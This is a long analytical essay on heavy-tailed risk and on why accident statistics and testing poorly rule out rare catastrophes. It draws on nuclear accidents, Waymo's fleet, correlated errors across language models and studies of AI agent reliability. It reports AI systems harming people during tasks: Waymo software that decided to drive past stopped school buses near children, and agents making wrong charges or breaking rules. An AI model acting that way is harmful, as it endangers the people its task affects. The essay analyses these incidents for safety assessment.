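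More data helps little. At this exponent, the average of even a very long record falls below the true mean about nine times in ten, and collecting ten times as many losses narrows the typical gap by only about a fifth. With thin tails, it would narrow the gap by two thirds. Personal experience is no better a guide. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates that with an exponent of 1.15, more than 90% of outcomes are better than the true average.

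Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimated how far the historical average understates the true mean casualties of wars. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. A simple fit to the data suggested an infinite mean, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive. They therefore rescaled the casualty figures so that the world's population, then 7.2 billion, corresponded to infinity, fitted the tail to the rescaled figures and converted the result back. This gave a finite mean at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. Casualty figures are often little more than guesses, but Cirillo and Taleb found that the tail changed little when they varied the figures within the range of historians' estimates.

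### The cost of nuclear accidents

The best-known attempt to measure a tail like this for a technology is *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), which lists 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. It includes any event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of property damage. The cost of each accident covers destroyed property, evacuation, clean-up, fines and lost output, plus $6 million per death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost.

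For accidents after 1980 that cost over $20 million, Wheatley and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.55, which makes the expected cost of an accident infinite unless one assumes a maximum. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, they put the average loss worldwide at about $1.5 billion a year. If the maximum is ten times higher, a cost no accident has yet reached, the figure rises to about $5.5 billion.

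Over the same period, the industry's ordinary record improved even as the tail grew heavier. Accidents per reactor became less frequent from the 1970s onwards, and the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that the reforms after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, and perhaps even made extreme ones more common. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. As they acknowledge, better reporting of small accidents would also have lowered the median. The shape of the later period's tail also depends largely on a few of its 59 accidents, led by Fukushima and Chernobyl.

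Researchers disagree about the exponent. Earlier studies found values between 0.6 and 0.8. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that if one accident makes up 60% of the total, a pure Pareto curve would need an exponent of 0.4. It argues that the largest accidents do not follow the curve, because past a certain point an accident runs out of control and grows far larger than expected from the smaller ones.

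Some nuclear experts object to fitting any statistical distribution to past accident losses. Every reactor is different, and engineers change their designs after each major accident, so past losses may not be a sample from any fixed distribution. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem with clients who learn from their mistakes, and still find stable patterns. They also admit to "tremendous estimation uncertainty" in their forecasts. All the published exponents are below 1, so the dispute is over how much a few accidents dominate total losses. The exact exponent matters much more for forecasts than for the conclusion that a few accidents dominate.

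### When one accident can only do so much

Most car crashes, by contrast, can harm only the people in and around a few vehicles. When the harm from each failure is limited in this way, average performance is much more informative, because a fault can outweigh a better average only if it causes failures fairly often.

Kalra cited a US rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles. A fault that killed five people each time would match that rate by itself if it occurred about once every 450 million miles. Waymo's cars have already driven 271 million miles, so a large fleet would encounter such a fault fairly soon. A fault that killed 10,000 people at once would match the rate if it occurred about once every 890 billion miles, more than 3,000 times the distance Waymo has covered. Airliners fall between these extremes because a crash kills at most a few hundred people, though the same fault can cause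 more than one crash, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice.

Taleb thinks the probabilities of rare events are too hard to calculate in heavy-tailed fields, so people do better to limit the harm these events can do to them. A software company can follow this advice by restricting how much money an AI agent may spend or how many files it may delete. But a limit can pass the loss to someone else. Wheatley and colleagues note that insurers cap what they will pay for a nuclear accident, which leaves governments and the public to cover the rest.

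### Failing together

The harm from a car crash is limited when only one car is at fault. But a fleet may run thousands of copies of the same software, so a software fault is in every car. When many copies or components fail together because they share one fault, it is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 copies of a program, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The company should expect an average of three failures a day, whether the copies fail independently or all together. Independent failures would be spread across most days, while joint failures would stop all 3,000 copies at once, about one day in every 1,000.

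| | Independent failures | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 3 | 3 |
| Days without any failure | 5% | 99.9% |
| Likely worst day in ten years | about 11 failures | 3,000 failures |
| Average of (failures per day)² | 12 | 9,000 |

If the copies fail independently, the chance that all 3,000 fail on the same day is 0.001³⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If they all share the same fault, they all fail together about once every three years. A manager would usually see several months, and often years, of perfect service before that happened.

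If harm simply adds up, grouping the failures doesn't change the expected total. Three crashes a day for a thousand days injure as many people as 3,000 crashes in one day, as long as each crash is equally bad. Usually, though, each crash would be worse when thousands happen at once. A city has enough ambulances for three crashes, and a hospital has enough staff to cover for three broken systems, but neither can cope with 3,000. If harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, as in the last row of the table, the shared fault does 750 times as much expected harm as independent faults with the same average failure rate. Even if only a tenth of each copy's failure chance comes from a shared fault and the rest is independent, expected harm is about 910, or some 76 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

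Taleb gives an example from finance with the same structure. A trader signs a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's market move. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the trader makes 2. In another, the market doesn't move for six days, then moves by 5, and the trader loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks. Taleb says a firm went bust on bets of this kind in 2017 after correctly predicting that markets would be calmer than expected.

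He also points out that some losses make later gains impossible. If 100 people each gamble at a casino for a day and the 28th loses everything, the other 99 can still play, and the average result across the group is a fair summary. If one person gambles for 100 days and loses everything on day 28, they can't play on the remaining days, so an average that includes winnings from those days is misleading. An expected-harm calculation that credits a machine with decades of savings is misleading in the same way if one failure could bankrupt the operator or destroy what the machine was supposed to protect.

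People can also fail together, for instance when an icy road or a bad training manual affects many of them. But they differ in age, habits and experience, and no event makes 3,000 drivers fall asleep in the same minute. Replacing them with copies of one program removes that variety, even if every copy is a better driver.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company could try to restore some variety by using models from several suppliers, but this helps only if the models fail on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33%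 of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, different suppliers' models will become worse backups for one another as they become more accurate.

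Random picking understates how often people would make the same mistake, because a tempting wrong answer would attract many of them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a human benchmark from forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o and of models from the Claude and Gemini families had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is approximate, because GPT-4o is now an old model and the human figure comes from separate research.

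The most important measure for a backup system is how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. Chen's prediction from the overlap in errors between each pair of models was 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. Every model failed on just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, although that is unlikely to explain all 17.

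When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. A majority vote can be wrong even when some of them are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. Exam questions are very different from accidents, and two models that miss the same problem need not share a dangerous fault. Still, these results are a reason not to estimate the chance that two suppliers' models will both fail by multiplying their failure rates.

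### Waymo and the school buses

A recent case shows how a fault can spread through a fleet whose average performance is excellent. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On August 20, 2025, Waymo produced a new release of its driving software that changed how it predicted what other road users would do next. Most of Waymo's cars had the release by mid-September.

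An older feature was designed to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The two parts were dangerous together, though neither seems dangerous by itself. A car would stop for a school bus, determine from the new predictions that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo states that the system "reasoned that it should proceed".

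Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, when one of its cars in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The regulator noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

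Waymo's engineers had noticed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often, and they identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The Austin school district did not agree that the problem was solved. It had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

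By then the district had documented 19 violations. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were traveling to and from school. On November 24 Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had done so.

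On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions. It also said that its systems for detecting and avoiding people had kept working as the cars passed the buses.

The next incident that federal investigators described in detail had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars in uncertain situations, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation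 Safety Board, counts six vehicles that passed the bus. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, four of which passed before the Waymo car did, and there were no crashes.

In this case the software had hesitated correctly and a human supervisor gave it the wrong answer, while human drivers were breaking the same law on the same street. Anyone who uses the school-bus incidents against Waymo needs to know how often human drivers pass stopped buses. Waymo's safety board looked at those rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not give them.

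In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was fully installed (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on January 12 did.

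The vehicles shared this fault, but it did not cause a catastrophe. No bus incident led to a collision, and the fault does not overturn Waymo's strong crash record. At NHTSA's estimate of two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles between mid-September and November 17. Twelve citations over that distance is one every 1.5 million miles, and none would appear in a table of crashes.

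Every car had the same fault, but it caused a problem only when that car met a stopped bus, so the incidents were spread over several weeks and two cities. For thousands of cars to fail at the same moment, they would also need to share a trigger, such as a particular date, a lost network connection or a bad map update. School buses are partly a shared trigger, since they are all on the road at about the same times of day.

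Sharing software also has an advantage. Waymo could change every car within two weeks of starting to install the fix, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers. But a release had also put the fault into nearly every car within about a month, and if the inquiry finds that the fix was inadequate, every car will have had that weakness too.

### Accuracy and reliability in AI agents

AI agents now do work in which one mistake can delete a database or send money to the wrong person. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes their losses as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

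Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether AI agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). They used 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 simulated customer-service requests to an airline. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

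The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability on these tests. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only a little. These reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the general tasks they did not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

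The consistency score shows how reliability can differ from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2s − 1)². An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1. A second agent that solves each task on four attempts out of five also has an accuracy of 80%, but its consistency is 0.36. An employer can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail at any of them. Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when someone checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works alone.

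They left safety out of the overall score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" that an average would hide. Their separate safety score multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare.

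That score still gives little extra weight to the worst failures. A mild violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1, so the worst possible act counts only four times as much as the mildest. Leaking every customer's records would score the same 1 as any other severe violation. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a language model to judge what the agents had done, used few benchmarks and tested each with only one agent design. The slow growth in reliability is good evidence that a higher success rate does not make an agent dependable, but it doesn't measure the chance of a disaster.

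Consistency can make a shared failure worse. If 3,000 copies of an agent attempt the same task, and the agent fails it one time in five, about 600 copies will fail. If the agent is perfectly consistent and cannot do the task, all 3,000 will fail.

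## How much testing would rule out a rare catastrophe?

Testers estimating the chance of a disaster usually have no disasters to count. They run the system many times without one, then have to decide how reassuring that is.

A system with a failure probability of p per use gets through n independent uses cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can reject any value of p that would make such a clean run a fluke of 1 in 20 or rarer. The largest value that survives satisfies

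(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million such tests. The 95% describes the testing procedure, so a system whose failure rate is exactly 3/n would still pass all n tests one time in 20.

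In the two-operator example, where the large accident causes a loss of 20,000 units, the machine breaks even if the yearly chance of that accident is 0.45%. Showing that the chance is lower would take 3/0.0045, or about 667, years without a large accident. A regulator could instead run 667 machines for one year, but this works only if they fail independently. If a single event would trigger a fault they all share, the 667 machines provide only one year of evidence about that event.

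The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the failure rate stays constant and that the tester notices every failure.

### Deaths per mile

Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

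Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles needed for harder questions and for milder outcomes.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

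The figures in the lower rows are so large because the tester has to count deaths, which are rare. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events of any kind, and at the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost exactly the distance in the first row, but they included fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in one of the other cars. Shaban, an investigative reporter for NBC Bay Area, called it the first fatal US collision to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw him into the path of another car.

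Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 driverless crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, mentions no other death. The review ends three and a half months before Waymo's mileage count does, so the known total of two fatal crashes could be too low.

A third fatal crash is not in the count because it happened in August 2026 and in Dallas, outside the five areas Waymo includes. An SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles an hour.

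At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have two or fewer deaths about 41% of the time. The evidence is far stronger for more frequent outcomes.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Chance of so few if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | effectively zero |
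| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | effectively zero |
| Death | 3.0 | 2 | 41% |

With two fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound rises from 3/n to 6.3/n, which is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The record therefore rules out Waymo's cars being much more than twice as deadly as the average driver, but it cannot show that they are less deadly. To show that, Waymo would need about 560 million miles in total with no further fatal crash, or 690 million with one more.

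Rates based on only a few crashes are also unstable. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cited a Berkeley researcher who divided Waymo's mileage at the time, 127 million, by its two fatal crashes. That gave one death per 64 million miles, worse than the human figure of one per 80 million. With the same two crashes and today's mileage, the rate would be one per 136 million, which is better than the human figure. Koopman said in Zipper's article to expect a clear answer at around 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would reach 2 billion in 2035, though its fleet is growing.

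Other drivers caused both crashes, but excluding them would mean also excluding deaths that other drivers caused from the human average. Zero deaths in 271.3 million miles would give a bound of 1.1 per 100 million, which is just under the unadjusted human average but well above the adjusted one.

### Which human drivers?

RAND's benchmark was deaths per mile across the whole country, including motorways and rural roads, whereas Waymo's counts vehicles in serious crashes on ordinary streets in the areas where it operates.

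Comparing Waymo's two fatal crashes with the national rate therefore introduces errors in both directions. Fatal crashes in the United States involve about 1.4 vehicles for every person killed. The national rate spreads each death over the miles driven by all the vehicles involved, while Waymo's count attributes the whole death to the Waymo. Correcting for this raises the expected number from 3.0 to about 4.3 and lowers the 41% to roughly 20%. The comparison also favors Waymo, because its cars have driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where a crash is less likely to kill. Koopman adds that about half of Waymo's California miles are driven with no passenger on board, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt.

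The choice of comparison can even reverse the result. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers and concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs, though one crash made up a third of the evidence for that conclusion.

All of this concerns crashes that kill one or two people at a time. A fault that killed 10,000 people once every 890 billion miles would by itself match the death rate of human drivers. Ruling it out would take 2.7 trillion miles of testing, nearly as much as the country drives in a year.

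### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type, and engineers usually take this to mean less than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of the system running day and night. Ten thousand copies would need about 34 years.

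Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for a way around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered tracking how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix bugs, then projecting the trend forward. They found that debugging would take far too long to reach the required reliability.

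Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed in one hour out of 30,000, they would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, and testing each version for a few times 30,000 hours is feasible. But this calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Butler and Finelli made a more general objection, that confirming two versions are independent enough would require measuring how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the finished system.

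Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar limit the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Imagine an assessor who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, so that every rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates look less plausible than low ones, and averaging over what remains gives

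P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. Ten quiet years therefore justify even odds that the next ten will be quiet, and odds of ten to one that the next year will be. To be 99% sure of one more quiet year, the assessor would need to have observed 99 quiet years.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers have other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, careful working methods and experience with similar systems. They did not think anyone could use this evidence to support a believable failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and they suggested relying less on software.

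Driving has a less demanding target. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, use a rate below one accident per 100,000 hours as the level of an average driver in Germany. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 hours of driving without an accident. They still call test driving alone impractical, partly because a car must be safe enough for mass use before anyone lets it drive that much. They conclude that confidence in its safety must first come from another source.

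### Adding prior evidence without overstating it

Bayesian statistics combines test results with what engineers already believed. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. But nobody has a considered opinion about every possible failure rate, so assessors pick a convenient curve for the prior. With little data, the shape of that curve can determine the answer.

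Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference as a remedy in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some low value ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

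Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the rate is below a limit p, and the system has just completed n uses without a failure. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole of θ at ε, the highest rate it allows, where a clean run is least expected. It puts the remaining 1 − θ barely above p, where the system is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing anyway. The assessor's confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

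θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

This example uses RAND's limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and sets ε at a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is at least ten times safer than a human driver needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it is no deadlier than human drivers. One who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million, slightly more than RAND's figure, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 524 million.

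The rule of three is therefore not always the cautious choice, because a doubtful assessor needs more testing than it prescribes. The prior can reduce the required driving by about 200 million miles, but only if the 90% is justified. The test driving hasn't happened yet, so the justification has to come from design analysis, proofs, component tests or the record of a similar system. Much of that is inspection of reasoning in the broad sense, so making the best use of a short test record already depends on someone having examined how the system works.

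The method helps much less when the limit is one failure in a billion hours. The assessor who starts out 90% sure still needs about 830 million hours of testing without a failure.

### When the software changes

Test results apply only to the software version that was tested. Zipper quotes Koopman's advice that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after a major update, because bad software could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault.

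Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. A release that stayed in use for two months would cover about 33 million of them. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, we would only know that the release causes fewer than 9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate. No release is likely to stay in use long enough for anyone to measure its fatality rate.

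Starting again from zero would be too strict, because most of the code usually stays the same. Insurers give a short record a weight of w/(w + K), where w is the amount of exposure and K grows with the randomness of the claims and shrinks as the real differences between risks get larger. The rest of the weight goes to the average of similar risks.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts this approach to self-driving cars. Human driving changes slowly, so an insurer can treat old claims as evidence about current drivers, but Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in risk. The model adjusts for each release separately and allows its performance to vary by city. With 648 crashes over 116 million miles, the weight on a city's own record was between 0.12 and 0.46. Deaths are rarer than the ordinary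 crashes counted here, so a record of deaths would deserve much less weight.

Miles driven before an update also cannot show whether the update introduced a dangerous fault. If there is a 5% chance that it did, no number of those miles can raise confidence in the new version above 95%. Waymo's safety research director, Trent Victor, told Zipper that every major update goes through road tests, simulation and a readiness review. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which is a sensible way to measure its past effect on safety because splitting them would leave too few in each group. But the pooled record is weak evidence about future releases.

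### Searching for the worst cases

So far the tester has tested situations as they arise, which is a poor way to look for something rare. Outcome testing has much better methods, and a fair comparison with inspection should include them.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an early method for finding rare failures. The researchers tested agents that controlled a simulated car and a simulated human body. Random testing could miss an agent's catastrophic failures even when it used as much computing power as training had. But earlier versions of the same agent, saved partway through training, failed much more often. The researchers trained a second network on those failures to predict which situations were dangerous, and concentrated their tests there. This let them find failures and estimate their frequency orders of magnitude faster than random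 testing did.

To correct for the extra tests, they used importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did with language models. If P(x) is how often situation x comes up in real use and Q(x) is how often it comes up in the tests, then a failure in x counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure. Suppose one trip in 10,000 is in thick fog, and the tester puts fog in half the tests. Each failure in fog then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the car fails in a fifth of its foggy tests, 100 tests will produce about 10 failures, which gives an estimate of one failure per 50,000 trips. Random testing would take 50,000 trips, on average, to produce one failure.

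Multilevel splitting, another method of rare-event simulation, doesn't require the tester to know which situations are dangerous. It breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. The tester runs a thousand simulated drives, keeps the 10% that came closest to a collision, restarts many copies of them from their closest moments with new random events, and again keeps the closest 10%. After six rounds, the remaining drives are one-in-a-million cases, and the tester has run about 6,000 simulations instead of several million. The method needs failures that build up gradually. If a car stops properly for a school bus and then drives on, its distance from other vehicles gives little warning of the failure.

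Companies can also test their systems on disasters that happened under human operators. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are better evidence about deaths than two fatal crashes in 271 million miles can be. However, they cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, and the software may cause other kinds.

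A simulation's results depend on what its builders include. Popov and colleagues' model follows a car through eight states, which combine fast or slow driving, intersections or open road, and the presence or absence of a hazard. It can show which component contributes most to accidents. In the version they describe, every hazard calls for braking, so a fault that made braking the wrong response would not appear.

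### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues proposed a method for cases where a tester is unwilling to cause failures or unable to find any. It extrapolates from the worst results in a test, even if none of them is a failure.

They start from the fact that a language model's answer is partly random, so every query has some probability p of drawing out a harmful response. For a specific harmful output, the tester can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues convert p into a risk score, −log(−log p), and look only at the highest scores in the test. On that scale, they found, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a level τ falls roughly in a straight line:

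log(share of queries above τ) ≈ aτ + b

The tester fits a and b to the highest scores, such as the top ten, and extends the line. One query in n should then score above (−log n − b)/a, where a is negative.

Here is an invented example, in which the tester has run 1,000 queries.

| How rare the query is | Its chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
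| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 42% | forecast |

The model would almost certainly give no harmful answer during the test, but a million queries would probably include one with close to a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behavior they studied included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that gain power. By their count, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is good accuracy for a failure nobody has seen, but an error of a factor of ten is enough to change which operator wins in the two-operator example.

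*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when such forecasts go wrong. The line must stay straight beyond the test data, but it bends if the tail of the risk scores is heavier or lighter than the formula assumes. The test must also include the kinds of query that produce the highest risks in use. If only one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to help with something it should refuse, a test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, and the forecast would be too low.

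Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this kind with real prompts. They took chatbot users' prompts that a filter had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Random noise pushes these forecasts slightly upwards on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all eleven underestimates.

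### Training a model to be forecastable

No forecasting method can solve this if a model's behavior on common prompts carries no information about its behavior on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small set to represent the test and a large set to represent real use. They used the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. An adjustment could reduce the error by making the model as dangerous as forecast, so they allowed only adjustments that lowered a risk score.

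In one experiment, a language model had instructions never to reveal a password, and the risk was that some prompt would make the model reveal it. Training aimed at better forecasts of this risk cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to be safer. Both methods lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount, but training for forecasts changed the model's ordinary answers much less.

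The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simple simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, about as much as it did from training the agent to perform better. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut the error by a factor of about 3.

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. A larger limitation is that, although the small set could lack a rare kind of input, the large set had to contain some examples of it, or the training would have had no error to correct. Developers can therefore use the method to make a known kind of rare failure show up in an ordinary test, but the forecast may be as wrong as before for a kind that nobody has collected.

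### What aimed tests miss

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not cleared to drive on. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI, it stood there for over two minutes before an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers reported only back pain. Tests of city driving would have missed this fault because they would not have included the freeway, and so would tests of freeway driving, because they would have used cars cleared for it. To find the fault on purpose, a tester would have had to imagine a car going somewhere its own software was supposed to keep it from going.

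Conditions can also change after testing. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and many Waymos stopped and blocked intersections. The cars could handle a dark traffic light by treating it as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo later explained that the power cut had produced more requests than its staff could answer quickly. A test of one car at one dark light would not have revealed this problem. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Construction changes from week to week, so cars encounter sites that did not exist when their makers tested them.

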